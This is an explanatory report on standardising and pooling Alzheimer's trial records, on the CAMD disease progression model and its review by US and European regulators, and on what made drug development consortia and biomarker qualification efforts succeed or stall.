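Suppose two companies give patients the same short test, in which they try to recall 10 words, answer 8 questions about the date and place, and name 5 objects. Company A records the number of mistakes and the date of each visit, while Company B records the number of correct answers and the visit number. If a patient skips a part, Company B's staff enter a 0 for it and explain why on a separate form. The table shows the entries for one patient from each trial.

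| Company | Visit | Words | Date and place | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 March 2004 | RECALL = 5 | ORIENT = 2 | NAMING = 1 |
| A | 1 September 2004 | RECALL = 6 | ORIENT = 3 | NAMING = 1 |
| B | Visit 1 | Q2 = 5 | Q3 = 6 | Q1 = 4 |
| B | Visit 3 | Q2 = 4 | Q3 = 5 | Q1 = 0 (skipped) |

If an analyst simply adds up each row, A's patient goes from 8 to 10 and B's from 15 to 9. If the analyst then reads these totals as mistakes, B's patient appears to have improved by 6 points and the two patients by 2 on average, although both actually got worse.

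The analyst first has to match the names, so that Q2 and RECALL become the same item. Company B's scores then have to be converted from words right to mistakes, so 4 right out of 10 becomes 6 mistakes. The analyst also has to match visits by the number of days since the first visit. Company A's second visit came after 182 days, or 26 weeks, which is visit 3 on B's schedule. Matching it with B's second visit, at week 13, would compare six months of decline with three. Counting days also removes the exact dates, as the privacy rules require.

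The skipped part is easier to miss. If the analyst turns round company B's scores but treats the 0 as a real result, the patient appears to have got all five objects wrong. The total rises from 8 mistakes to 14, and the average decline for the two patients comes out at 4 points. On the two parts that both patients completed, each made only 2 more mistakes than before. The correctly mapped rows for week 26 look like this:

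| Patient | Day | Item | Original entry | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 182 | Words | 6 | 6 |
| A | 182 | Date and place | 3 | 3 |
| A | 182 | Objects | 1 | 1 |
| B | 182 | Words | 4 | 6 |
| B | 182 | Date and place | 5 | 3 |
| B | 182 | Objects | 0 (skipped) | missing |

The analyst still has to decide what to do about the missing score.

### The cost of converting old trials

Compton told the Institute of Medicine's workshop that CAMD took nine months to remove identifying details from 6,100 patients' records and convert them to a common format. Scientists at the companies did much of the mapping, so C-Path's own spending would be less than the full cost.

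The FDA tried something similar, spending about 7 million dollars to convert about 100 old drug applications, or roughly 70,000 dollars each. It started without choosing a scientific question, and found that the right way to reorganise the data depended on the question. Compton advised converting only what a project needs. C-Path's database still follows this advice in places. It uses uniform names for the main Alzheimer's drugs but leaves the names of other medicines as each company wrote them.

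Collecting data in the standard format from the start is much easier than converting it later. Enrique Aviles of C-Path told Alzforum in 2011 that it "requires no more effort than doing it any other way". At the 2010 launch, CAMD's drug companies had agreed to use the Alzheimer's standard in their future applications to regulators.

About half of the trial datasets the FDA received in 2010 and 2011 already used the main CDISC format. Since December 2016, according to Neville and colleagues, the FDA and Japan's regulator have required CDISC formats for all new drug applications. The FDA wanted standard formats mainly to make its reviews faster and better. Its staff had built a program that ran more than 200 safety checks on data in the standard format. Within a month, reviewers using the program had found previously unnoticed cases of pancreatitis and severe allergic reactions.

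The requirement probably made newer trials cheaper to pool, since companies now do most of the formatting for their own applications. Before the rule, when Pfizer pooled placebo and control patients from hundreds of its own trials, it used only fairly recent ones, because the older trials had not used standards or had applied them differently. This is only indirect evidence that standardized trials are cheaper to pool, since it doesn't compare costs before and after 2016.

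The rule also doesn't cover abandoned drugs, a major source of Alzheimer's records, because companies never file applications for them. Companies still have a reason to use the format from the start, because they don't know which drugs will fail. Academic trials that aren't meant to support an application are under less pressure to use it, and in 2011 the largest Alzheimer's trial group in US universities had no plans to switch. Even with a common format, companies can use different versions of a test, such as one with 11 items and another with 13.

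### What conversion can lose

Some specialists worried that converting old records would damage them. Kush said that information is lost when researchers collect data in different ways and map them to a standard later. Vicki Seyfert-Margolis of the FDA warned that a poor conversion could make a result impossible to trace to its source. Neville and colleagues reply that they lined up the 11 common ADAS-Cog items while noting how each company had given the test. Similarly, the "original entry" column in the example lets a later analyst find and undo a mistake.

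Keeping the original entry does not help if the entry lacks detail. Neville and colleagues describe the database as holding scores for individual items, but Ueckert and colleagues found such ADAS-Cog scores in only eight of the 20 trials it contained in November 2012. For three of those eight, they had to drop the word recognition test, in which patients see old and new words and say which ones they have seen before. The files recorded whether the patient had "recalled" each word but not whether the answer was correct. The companies may never have supplied that detail, or it may have been lost in the conversion.

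Even after a perfect conversion, researchers can use only the data that the trials have in common. CAMD later built a computer model of how Alzheimer's progresses and had to use the ADAS-Cog because it was the only measure consistently available from every source.

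## The Alzheimer's disease progression model and its review, 2009 to 2013

CAMD used the pooled records to build a computer model that lets companies test the design of an Alzheimer's trial before paying for the trial. A company enters an assumed drug effect, such as a 30 percent slowing of decline, and a trial design, such as 600 patients per group for 78 weeks. The program then simulates thousands of trials and counts how many detect the effect. Brian Corrigan of Pfizer and Klaus Romero of C-Path led the project, and the statistical consultancy Metrum Research Group did much of the modelling.

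Companies already ran simulations on their own data. But Ito and colleagues (2010) pointed out that the right size for a trial depends heavily on how fast patients decline without the drug. Suppose a company expects placebo patients to worsen by 6 points a year, and they worsen by only 4. A drug that halves the decline prevents 2 points of decline instead of 3. The number of patients needed is proportional to the inverse square of the effect, so the company needs (3/2)², or 2.25, times as many as it planned.

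### What went into the model

The model predicts scores on the 70-point ADAS-Cog, where higher scores mean worse cognition. The fullest public account is the European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion of a novel data driven model of disease progression* (2013), which describes three sources of data.

| Source | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Published trials, 1990 to 2010 | 73 trials, with 17,235 patients in the groups used | Average scores of patients on placebo or one of three marketed drugs |
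| Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a public-private study that observes patients without treating them | 186 patients with Alzheimer's | Each patient's scores over about two years |
| CAMD database | Nine trials, about 3,200 patients | Each placebo or control patient's scores |

Counts of CAMD patients in the same nine trials range from 3,179 to 3,255 across documents. The modellers used the trials available in September 2010. The database's later totals of more than 6,000 patients include trials that companies added afterwards. *From Evidence Synthesis to Trial Optimization* (Polhamus, Rogers and colleagues, 2012) lists only eight CAMD trials, with 2,518 patients. It seems to leave out a trial of 639 patients that the team had set aside to test the model.

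Pfizer and Metrum had built an earlier version without the pool. *A Longitudinal Dose-response Model for the Progression of Alzheimers Disease* (2011), by Rogers, Ito and colleagues, used published averages, ADNI and the placebo patients from two trials that Pfizer supplied. So one company could do much of this modelling with public data and its own records. According to *The Value of Evidence Synthesis*, by Rogers, Polhamus and colleagues, the pool helped the team estimate how much patients vary within a trial and how much trials vary from one another. It also gave them real trials to check the predictions against. The European agency's advisers also credited the pool with the estimate of the placebo effect, but the modellers said that this estimate came mainly from the published averages.

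### Why averages were not enough

An earlier analysis of published averages had estimated the decline at about 5.5 points a year. It could not detect an effect of age, probably because the average age varied so little between trials. It also could not show how much individual patients differed, which a company needs to know to choose the size of a trial.

Trial averages can even reverse the apparent relationship between severity and rate of decline. Doctors often measure severity with the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a short test scored out of 30 on which a lower score is worse. Suppose that in one trial, patients who start with an MMSE of 16 worsen by 6 ADAS-Cog points a year and those who start at 18 worsen by 5. In a second trial, patients who start at 20 worsen by 7 and those who start at 22 by 6. Within each trial, milder patients decline more slowly. But with equal numbers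 of patients at each level, the first trial averages 5.5 points a year at a mean MMSE of 17 and the second averages 6.5 at a mean of 21, so milder patients appear to decline faster.

*Combining Summary-level and Patient-level Data for Longitudinal Dose-Response Models* (Rogers, 2011) shows the same reversal in simulated data from six trials. Investigators randomize patients to treatments within a trial but not to the trials themselves, so trials can differ in many ways besides severity. Statisticians can try to adjust for these differences using only group averages, but each trial has few groups, and they are designed to be alike.

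Individual records let the team estimate the decline for different kinds of patient. *The Value of Evidence Synthesis* reports the predictions in the table, which show worsening over one year without placebo or drug effects. A person can have zero, one or two copies of ApoE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's.

| MMSE at start | Men, no ApoE4 | Men, two copies | Women, no ApoE4 | Women, two copies |
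|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.1 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| 21 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| 26 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

The rate of decline depended most on severity. Younger patients declined somewhat faster, by 4.9 points a year at age 69 compared with 4.0 at age 80, and one copy of ApoE4 made almost no difference. The estimates are uncertain, with a 90 percent range of 2.0 to 7.1 points for the average decline in men with an MMSE of 21 and no ApoE4.

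### The equations

The European agency published an abridged account without the equations, but the modellers' conference posters give them. The main one describes a patient's expected score:

ln(θ / (1 − θ)) = η + αt + P(t) + D(t)

Here θ is the expected score divided by 70, and t is the number of weeks since the patient joined a treatment group. The patient's starting level is η, and α is the rate of decline. P(t) is the effect of being on placebo or in a trial at all, and D(t) is the additional effect of a drug. Both are zero for ADNI patients, who were not in a treatment trial.

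The logarithm on the left keeps the expected score between 0 and 70. For a patient who starts at 21, θ is 0.3 and the left side is −0.85. If α adds 0.28 a year, the expected score rises to 25.3 after one year and 30.0 after two. The same 0.28 would raise a score of 60 to only 62.2, because there is less room left on the scale. The final model used a more flexible version of this curve that works in the same way.

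**Differences between patients.** The model draws each patient's η and α from normal distributions, which have averages that depend on severity:

average η = a + b(M − 21)

average α = c + d(M − 21)

M is the patient's MMSE at the start. For a patient with an MMSE of 21, a is the average starting level and c the average rate of decline. The numbers b and d set how much these change with each MMSE point. Each trial has its own a and c, and its own spread of patients around them. Polhamus and colleagues added age, sex and ApoE4 to the rate of decline. In the same notation, the second line becomes:

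average α = c + d(M − 21) + f(A − 75) + gS + h(n)

A is age in years, and f is the change in the rate for each year of age. S is 1 for women and 0 for men, so g is the difference between the sexes. The adjustment for n copies of ApoE4 is h(n), and h(0) is zero.

**Placebo effect.** Patients in a trial often improve a little at first and then resume their decline. The model describes this temporary improvement as the difference between two fading curves:

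P(t) = B(e^(−pt) − e^(−qt))

B sets the size of the effect and is negative because a lower score is better. q controls how quickly the improvement builds up, and p, which is smaller, controls how slowly it wears off. At week 0 both curves equal 1 and cancel out, and after a long time both are close to zero.

**Drug effect.** The marketed drugs relieve symptoms, and the model describes their effect as:

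D(t) = E × Z^γ × t / (T + t)

Z is the dose as a multiple of a reference dose, and γ sets how strongly the effect depends on dose. E is the full effect at the reference dose, and is also negative. T is the number of weeks the drug takes to reach half its full effect. After that the patient declines at the usual rate, but from a better position. To simulate a disease-modifying drug, which would slow the decline itself, the user reduces the average α by a chosen percentage. The team had no data from a drug known to slow the decline.

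**Scatter in the scores.** A patient may do better or worse than expected on the day of a test. The model draws the recorded score, divided by 70, from a beta distribution, a bell-like or lopsided curve confined between 0 and 1:

score / 70 ~ Beta(θτ, (1 − θ)τ)

This distribution has mean θ and variance θ(1 − θ) / (τ + 1), so a larger τ means less scatter. Some earlier models used a normal distribution instead, which can produce impossible scores such as −2 or 73.

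**Dropout.** The chance that a patient is still in the trial at time t is:

e^(−r t^s), where ln r = u + v(M − 21) + w(A − 75)

The patient's dropout rate is r, and s determines whether the risk of leaving rises or falls over time. Each trial has its own baseline, u. The effects of severity and age are v and w, respectively.

The team estimated all of these numbers with Bayesian methods, which start with a plausible range for each number and narrow it using the data. This let them combine individual scores with published averages while giving each the right weight.

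### A simulated trial

Suppose a company wants to test a drug that halves the rate of decline, with 600 patients in each group for 78 weeks. The program first draws an MMSE, age, sex and ApoE4 status for each patient and randomly assigns the patient to drug or placebo. It then draws the patient's starting level, rate of decline, scores and dropout time. The four invented patients below show the result. For simplicity, the example ignores the placebo effect, and the drug halves each patient's own α.

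| Group | Expected score at start | α per year without the drug | Expected score, week 78 | Recorded score, week 78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 21 | 0.28 | 27.6 | 31 |
| Drug | 21 | 0.28 | 24.2 | 22 |
| Placebo | 28 | 0.40 | 38.4 | missing (left in week 60) |
| Drug | 14 | 0.20 | 15.8 | 17 |

Once the program has 1,200 such patients, it compares the two groups as a statistician would in a real trial. According to the European agency's opinion, about a third of patients drop out by week 78, which leaves 400 in each group. The change in score has a standard deviation of about 10.5 points, so the standard error of the difference between the groups is 10.5 × √(2/400), or 0.74 points. The trial succeeds if the drug group does better by at least 1.96 standard errors, which is about 1.5 points.

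The program also draws a different average decline for each imaginary trial, because real trials vary. This makes a large difference to the result:

| Placebo group's decline over 78 weeks | Points saved by the drug | Trials that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.5 | 52% |
| 5.0 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 6.6 | 3.3 | 99% |

If a third of the imaginary trials fell into each row, 81 percent would succeed, and this percentage is the design's power. A company that considered only the typical decline of 6.6 points would expect 99 percent. CAMD's team simulated 10,000 trials for each design and also counted the successes, but used a more elaborate statistical test that included the scores from earlier visits.

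Companies had often been too optimistic in other ways. Some assumed a decline of 6 points a year, a standard deviation of 8 points and a dropout rate of 25 percent. By the same simple calculation, with all three assumptions and 600 patients per group, a drug that slows decline by 30 percent would succeed in nearly every trial. In Polhamus and colleagues' simulations, it succeeded in 76 percent of trials.

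### Which trial designs worked best

The team compared two short trial designs for drugs that relieve symptoms. In a parallel trial, each patient takes either the drug or placebo. In a crossover trial, each patient takes both, with a break in between. The crossover design needs fewer patients because each one serves as their own comparison.

The team assumed a drug that improves scores by 2.275 points at week 24, similar to donepezil, and reaches half its full effect in one week. A 12-week parallel trial with 150 patients had 77 percent power, while a crossover trial with 60 patients had about 85 percent.

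But the crossover trial underestimated the drug's effect by more. With T equal to 1, the drug has reached 6/7 of its full effect at week 6, 12/13 at week 12 and 24/25 at week 24. Measuring at week 6 therefore underestimates the week-24 effect by about 11 percent, and measuring at week 12 by about 4 percent. The simulations gave almost the same figures. A company that only wants to know whether the drug has any effect might accept the larger error.

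In its letter of 12 June 2013, the FDA concluded that a parallel trial of a purely symptomatic drug could be as short as 6 weeks, while a crossover trial needed at least 15. The 15 weeks are two 6-week treatment periods separated by a 3-week break. The team assumed that the drug's effect halves every week after a patient stops taking it, so an eighth of the effect would remain when the second period begins. A drug whose effect fades more slowly would need a longer break.

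For disease-modifying drugs, the alternative to a parallel trial was a delayed-start trial, which the FDA called a randomised-start design. One group takes the drug throughout, while the other takes placebo for 52 weeks and then the drug for 39 weeks. The late starters should catch up if the drug only relieves symptoms, but stay behind if it slows the disease. The table gives Polhamus and colleagues' estimates of statistical power with 600 patients per group.

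| Slowing of decline | Parallel, 78 weeks | Delayed start, difference at week 52 | Delayed start, differences at weeks 52 and 91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 54% | 43% | 27% |
| 30% | 76% | 66% | 46% |
| 40% | 86% | 82% | 62% |
| 50% | 93% | 90% | 74% |

The figures in the final European submission were slightly lower, at 89 and 72 percent for a drug that halves the decline. The FDA agreed that the parallel trial had more power than a comparison at week 52, because the two groups have more time to diverge. A delayed-start trial can provide better evidence that a drug changes the disease, but it has a lower chance of success. Even these figures leave out a further test of whether the gap between the groups stays stable, because experts had not agreed how stable it must be.

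### Testing the predictions

The team first checked the model against the data they had used to build it. The European agency found a good fit for most of the trials. The predicted effect of donepezil also matched an independent review of 24 trials, which found improvements of 2.0 points on the lower dose and 2.8 on the higher dose after 24 weeks. This is a limited check, because the model's estimate of the effect came from published trials of the same drug.

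At a meeting in April 2010, the FDA asked for a harder test. The team randomly chose one trial, study 1014, from those in the CAMD database that had at least 100 patients and lasted at least a year. They hid its scores from the modellers until the model was finished. The modellers then predicted the scores from the patients' characteristics, and the test was whether the real results fell within the 90 percent prediction range.

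The trial's results fell within the model's predicted range, but near the bottom. The patients started with better scores than the model predicted and worsened by only about 3 points in 78 weeks, much less than usual. CAMD argued that the model had correctly placed this trial at the low end of possible outcomes. That is fair, but trials differ so much that the predicted range was wide, and the test was not very difficult to pass. One trial also cannot show how often the model would fail.

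The European agency asked whether there had been any other independent test, and CAMD said no. The agency also asked what would happen if the team left out each trial in turn and predicted it from the rest. CAMD had only compared its estimates with and without study 1014, and found little difference. CAMD expected similar results for the other trials because the team had chosen most of the model's structure in advance. The agency accepted this but recommended that companies run the model on data it had not been fitted to. CAMD replied that some were already doing so, with similar results.

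### The regulators' questions

Much of the European review was about what the model left out. The agency's guideline recommends adjusting for a patient's starting score on the main measure, here the ADAS-Cog, but the team had used the starting MMSE score instead. CAMD explained that the two were closely correlated and that companies use the MMSE to decide who can enter a trial, so a user could see the effect of changing the entry rules. The agency accepted the argument, although the team had never tested adjusting for the ADAS-Cog score.

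Other gaps came from the pooled data. The team left out patients' education because companies had recorded it in ways that still differed too much after CAMD converted the records to a common format. They left out brain scans and spinal fluid tests because many trials had not collected them. The agency also wanted a model of how well patients cope with daily life, but the trials had used many different scales to measure this.

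The FDA's reviewers ran the model on their own computers and reproduced CAMD's figures and tables. They asked CAMD to describe the model in detail and display its assumptions to users. They also advised each company to update those assumptions before using the model for its own drug.

From the first meeting with the FDA, the review took more than three and a half years:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
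| 3 November 2009 | First meeting with the FDA |
| 10 February 2010 | Letter of intent to the European agency |
| 28 April 2010 | FDA asks for a test on an unseen trial |
| 1 September 2010 | European agency meets the team, which receives written advice in January 2011 |
| 22 November 2011 | CAMD sends its main submission to the FDA |
| 27 March 2012 | FDA sends comments, and CAMD answers in August |
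| 14 January 2013 | CAMD sends the FDA the simulation tool |
| 20 March 2013 | CAMD applies to the European agency |
| 12 June 2013 | FDA declares the tool "fit-for-purpose" |
| 19 September 2013 | European agency adopts its final opinion, after a public consultation |

The European agency qualified the model, while the FDA called it "fit-for-purpose", the term it uses for tools it cannot formally qualify because they keep changing. According to Alzforum, this was the first trial simulation tool for any disease to go through such a review. The Pink Sheet's trade report *FDA Adapts Drug Development Tool Procedures to Adopt Alzheimer’s Simulation Tool* suggested that the way the FDA accepted the tool might matter as much as the tool itself.

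### What companies may use it for

Companies can use the simulations to justify a trial's length, size and schedule of visits, and the FDA wrote that this could make its review of the plan easier. Both agencies limited the model to mild and moderate Alzheimer's. Companies cannot use it to replace a real trial or a placebo group, and the European agency said it would not support such use.

CAMD had also suggested using the model to check surprising results found after a trial had ended, such as an apparent benefit in one subgroup. The European agency allowed this only to help decide whether to run another trial. It also warned that the model might become less accurate as patients and their care changed, because it reflected past trial participants.

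### Use since 2013

There is some evidence that companies used the model or its successors. Gillespie, one of the Metrum modellers, reported that a team had used the simulation software to compare trial designs in a real drug development programme. Conrado, Denney and colleagues (2014) fitted a new version to 15 trials and 4,495 patients to help design a trial of a new Alzheimer's drug. Neither account shows whether the simulations led to a better trial.

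C-Path's *Alzheimer’s Disease (AD) Clinical Trial Simulation Tool Terms and Conditions* requires users to say who will use the tool and for which analyses, so C-Path may know a lot about how companies have used it. But its public list of the consortium's achievements, *Alzheimer’s Consortium Regulatory Successes, Letters of Support and Timeline*, mentions no trial that a company designed with the tool.

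The tool was free, but C-Path recommends that users have advanced knowledge of both the statistics and the programming language R. In July 2026, C-Path's *Alzheimer's Disease Clinical Trial Simulation Tool* page listed access to the application as "under construction", but a version of the software was available from a public code repository.

C-Path has also tried to keep the model up to date. *Data Sharing and Standardization to Expand a Patient-Level Database* (Burton, Conrado and colleagues, about 2017) described a new version using data from 15 trials, up from nine, and a plan to seek the regulators' endorsement again. C-Path's timeline, which runs to 2023, lists no such endorsement. C-Path later added a feature for estimating the effect of patients dropping out because of COVID-19, according to its *Innovative Model-informed Drug Development Tools to Inform Trial Design in Neurological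 Diseases*.

The 2013 model is a poor fit for many of today's trials, which enrol people at an earlier stage. The main trial of lecanemab, for example, enrolled people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia. Its main measure was the Clinical Dementia Rating – Sum of Boxes, a scale that covers both thinking and daily life, which the 2013 model cannot predict. The ADAS-Cog also changes slowly in mild disease. For a man with an MMSE of 26 and no ApoE4, the model predicts a decline of 1.7 ADAS-Cog points a year, so a drug that halved the decline would make a difference of less than 1 point a year.

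C-Path has built a separate model for people with mild cognitive impairment and memory problems. It predicts scores on the newer scale and accounts for the size of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. The team built it with ADNI data and tested it on one drug trial. The FDA issued a letter of support in 2017, and the European agency issued one in 2018. With these letters, the agencies encouraged C-Path to continue but did not qualify the model. The European agency also urged companies to share patients' records from completed trials in this group, including those of patients who had taken the drug, so that C-Path could finish the model.

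## What made drug consortia productive, and where they fell short

The kidney tests and the Alzheimer's model both came from C-Path, so they can't show how well this kind of cooperation works elsewhere. By 2017, an estimated 400 or more medical consortia were operating worldwide, according to *Adaptation through Collaboration*. They shared different things on different terms, and some achieved very little.

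### How other consortia worked

The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), which supplied some of the records for C-Path's model, has scanned and tested volunteers at its clinics under a common protocol since 2004. Researchers who apply for access can download the results without waiting for ADNI's own scientists to publish. Slides from the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (FNIH) list ADNI as a $27 million partnership with 20 companies and two nonprofits. The companies helped pay for the study but did not have to reveal anything about their own drugs.

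PRO-ACT is closer to C-Path's Alzheimer's database. It pools records from completed trials in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control the muscles. Karpen and colleagues count 10,723 patient records from 23 trials. ALS patients decline at very different speeds, so companies have to run large trials. Several research groups have used the database to predict which patients will decline fast. Project Data Sphere does something similar for cancer, with more than 150 datasets from over 100,000 patients. By 2021, researchers had accessed its data nearly 20,000 times and published 81 papers.

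Some companies preferred to exchange data among themselves. TransCelerate, a nonprofit that ten large drug companies set up in 2012, runs an exchange in which members share records from placebo and standard-treatment groups. Outsiders have little way to tell what the exchange has produced.

Europe spent far more through the Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI), a partnership between the European Union and the European drug industry with a budget of more than 5 billion euros over two phases, the first starting in 2008. The EU paid universities, small companies and other partners, while the large drug companies contributed mostly staff time, data and laboratory work. Laverty and Meulien (2019), in *The Innovative Medicines Initiative*, wrote that it had delivered the "radical collaboration" drug development needed, but they were running IMI at the time. *Reflections on the Future of Pharmaceutical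 Public-Private Partnerships*, a more cautious review of evaluations of IMI, ADNI and two similar bodies, found useful databases, disease models and training programmes but described their effect as hard to measure.

The best record of what worked and what didn't comes from FNIH's Biomarkers Consortium, which began in 2006 and helped produce the kidney test for people. In *The Foundation for the National Institutes of Health Biomarkers Consortium* (2019), Menetski, Hoffmann and colleagues describe how it chooses projects. A working group writes a plan with a budget and an estimate of the chance of success. An executive committee with equal numbers of seats for the National Institutes of Health, the FDA and drug companies decides whether to approve it. FNIH starts raising money only after approval, and work begins once partners have committed the full amount. FNIH pays for each milestone only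 after company, government and university scientists all agree that the project has reached it. The results are public, and no partner gets exclusive rights.

By 2019 the consortium had launched more than 30 projects. Companies were using nine of the resulting tools to make decisions about trials, and the FDA had qualified one. Menetski and colleagues list 12 projects as completed, and for eight of those the highest achievement was a paper cited by other scientists. NIH Record's *Celebrating Two Decades of Biomarker Innovation* later credited the consortium with 35 validated "methods, materials or measures" and with helping to advance 26 treatments. That category is looser than tools companies use, so the 35 may not be comparable with the earlier nine.

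C-Path's sickle cell consortium yielded much less. The Doris Duke Charitable Foundation (2018) announced a grant to plan it, and C-Path (2020) launched it two years later to develop tools that regulators would endorse. It gathered six datasets with more than 6,000 patients, about as many as the Alzheimer's database held in 2012. C-Path has since closed the consortium, and C-Path's *Prior Efforts* lists no qualified tool from it and gives no reason for the closure. Some of the other closures on that list were not failures. A paediatric trials consortium became a separate nonprofit, and C-Path and CDISC dropped the name of their joint data standards project but continued the work.

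### What the regulator wanted

In 2010, the FDA brought the Biomarkers Consortium a problem with antibiotic trials. Companies usually test a new antibiotic against an old one because leaving a serious infection untreated would be unethical. They try to show that the new drug isn't much worse. They had traditionally judged success after treatment ended, but by then many patients would have recovered anyway, so a bad drug can look about as good as the old one.

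Suppose 75 percent of patients on the old drug improve by day 3, compared with 50 percent of untreated patients, but by week 3 the figures are 95 and 90 percent. A new drug with no effect would trail the old one by 25 points on day 3 but by only 5 points at week 3. If the trial allows the new drug to be up to 10 points worse, the ineffective drug would fail if patients were assessed on day 3 but pass if they were assessed at week 3.

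The consortium's team included FDA scientists and more than 15 drug companies. It reviewed old studies and recent company trials to find when antibiotics made a clear difference. For skin infections, it recommended checking whether the infected area had shrunk by at least 20 percent after 48 hours. For pneumonia caught outside hospital, it recommended looking for improvement in cough, breathlessness, chest pain and phlegm during the first four days. The FDA issued new guidance, and according to Menetski and colleagues, eight antibacterial drugs have won approval or wider use after trials that followed the team's recommendations. The companies could be fairly confident that the FDA would take the work into account, because it had asked for it.

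A regulator's involvement does not guarantee that it will accept the result. The FDA took part in C-Path's kidney transplant consortium, which assembled records on about 23,000 patients. The consortium wanted regulators to accept the iBox, a score that predicts whether a transplanted kidney will survive in the long term. Without such a score, companies have to run very long trials to show that a new drug is better than existing ones. The European Medicines Agency qualified the iBox in December 2022. The FDA had let the project into its qualification programme in 2020, but by March 2024 it had only agreed to review the detailed plan, the second of three stages. C-Path had narrowed its request by then. The agencies were judging slightly different requests, since C-Path wanted US companies to be able to use the score to win early approval.

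Companies also use tools that no regulator has formally accepted, as the Biomarkers Consortium's record of nine tools but only one qualification shows. *Has FDA's Drug Development Tools Qualification Program Improved Drug Development?* (Yang, Bousnina and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a heart failure questionnaire whose results the FDA considered when reviewing a drug in 2003, 17 years before it qualified the questionnaire.

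### Shared losses and sensitive data

Joseph Menetski of FNIH told Diagnostics World News (2019) that kidney safety made sense for a consortium because no company wants to make a drug that injures kidneys. The FDA's record offers some support for this. *Hurry Up and Wait* (Collins, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports that safety markers made up about 30% of the biomarker projects the FDA had accepted by July 2025 (18 of 61) and half of those it had qualified (four of eight). The numbers are small, and safety markers may also be easier to validate.

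Drug companies have good reason to want better measures for osteoarthritis. About 250 million people have it in the knee, and as of 2019 no approved drug slowed the damage to the joint. In 2007 the FDA had drawn attention to the lack of biomarkers for the disease. The Biomarkers Consortium compared 200 people whose disease had progressed with 400 controls. It found nine biochemical markers and 12 MRI measures that helped predict who would get worse, and the project led to more than 20 papers. But although all the companies needed the tool, the disease was hard to measure, and in 2019 the team still had to confirm the markers in other patients before regulators could qualify them.

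Asking for data with little competitive value seems to help, because companies have less to fear from sharing it. PRO-ACT uses trials that have already finished, and C-Path's Alzheimer's database began with placebo groups. But somebody still has to turn the data into a useful tool. The Biomarkers Consortium also approved a project on Alzheimer's placebo data in 2009, around the time C-Path was collecting its records, and that project produced only cited papers.

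Companies will sometimes share much more sensitive results. I-SPY2, a breast cancer trial that began as a Biomarkers Consortium project, tests several companies' experimental drugs in one phase 2 trial and uses biomarkers to work out which patients each drug helps. A poor result counts directly against a company's product. Companies presumably accept this because they also get an early answer about their own drug, which pooled placebo records could not provide.

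### Hosts, formats and contracts

The value of a neutral host is hard to judge because nearly every consortium has one. Karpen and colleagues consider a neutral host essential, but they work for one. C-Path hosted both the Alzheimer's project and the sickle cell project, so the host alone can't explain why only one produced a tool.

A company working alone doesn't need a host. Of the nine biomarker opinions the European agency issued between 2008 and 2020, three went to Bristol-Myers Squibb, according to *Biomarkers in Medicines Development*. All three covered ways of choosing patients for trials of an Alzheimer's drug, avagacestat, which the company later abandoned. A host matters more when rivals have to trust one another's data or share a tool.

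Karpen and colleagues argue that many data portals deter contributors with contracts they can't change, and that negotiating with each company works better. For example, a company might agree to share its records only if they make up less than a set percentage of the pool. Some old data are unavailable under any contract, because they exist only on paper in a storage facility or because the people who understood them left after a merger. Consortia can avoid this problem by collecting new data. *Toward actionable biomarkers in psychiatry*, a 2026 position paper, recommends that psychiatrists copy ADNI's shared protocols and central quality checks.

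The sickle cell consortium also had curated data, though, and C-Path already had years of experience with formats and contracts. The consortium may have lacked a specific enough goal. At the launch, its director said one aim was to provide a forum to "identify and address issues" in developing treatments. The Alzheimer's team had set out to simulate trials, and the antibiotics team had to decide what to measure and when. This is only a possible explanation, since C-Path had other aims for sickle cell too, but it fits the FDA's experience of converting old drug applications before anyone had chosen a question to answer.

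### Projects that take longer than their funding

Partnerships like these often have funding for only four to six years, according to *Reflections on the Future of Pharmaceutical Public-Private Partnerships*. Yang and colleagues found that the FDA took an average of six years to qualify a patient questionnaire or similar measure. A typical project could therefore run out of money before the FDA reached a decision.

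*Models and methods* draws on interviews with six leaders of IMI projects on Alzheimer's and other brain disorders. It lists IMI's emphasis on clear goals as a strength, but says that IMI had no mechanism for sustaining projects and needed central management of the projects' databases. C-Path's Parkinson's consortium had more time, and C-Path's *Critical Path for Parkinson's Announces Milestone Publication Highlighting FDA Support* (2026) describes FDA backing for a new biomarker after a decade of joint work.

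Steady funding for the host may not help a particular project. According to HigherGov, the FDA's commitments to C-Path under one agreement grew from $2.1 million to $97.8 million over about a decade. The sickle cell consortium opened during that period and still closed. The Biomarkers Consortium reduces this risk by raising all the money before a project starts, but that may prevent some good ideas from ever starting. Three of its approved projects were still looking for funding in 2019.

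### How few tools regulators have accepted

Critics of this work most often say that regulators have accepted very few tools. The table combines the counts from Collins and colleagues, Yang and colleagues and *Biomarkers in Medicines Development*. An outcome measure records how patients feel or function, often through a questionnaire.

| Programme | Period covered | Projects | Qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
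| FDA, biomarkers | To July 2025 | 61 accepted | 8 |
| FDA, outcome measures | To October 2024 | 86 listed | 7 |
| European agency, biomarkers | 2008 to 2020 | 77 procedures | 9 |

These figures make the record look a little worse than it is, because many of the projects are still under way and some of the European procedures were only requests for advice. Many of the applications also came from universities and single companies. Four of C-Path's 19 outcome measures were qualified, compared with three of the 67 from other applicants. C-Path may have done better simply because it started earlier, since applicants submitted all seven successful measures before December 2016.

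The FDA qualified three biomarkers in November and December 2025, its first since 2018, according to AgencyIQ's *With New Incubator, FDA Aims to Bolster Biomarker Capabilities*. One of the 11 biomarkers now qualified is a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for a direct benefit to patients. Collins and colleagues had found no qualified surrogate endpoints in July 2025.

Both the FDA and the applicants are slow. The FDA took a median of six months to review an initial letter, twice its target, and 14 months to review a detailed plan. Applicants took a median of 32 months to write that plan, or 47 months if it was for a surrogate endpoint. Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VIII Could Boost US FDA Biomarker Qualification Program Resources, Incentives* reports that FDA officials blamed delays on staff shortages. Some of the programme's supporters want to fund more staff with the fees that companies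 already pay for drug reviews.

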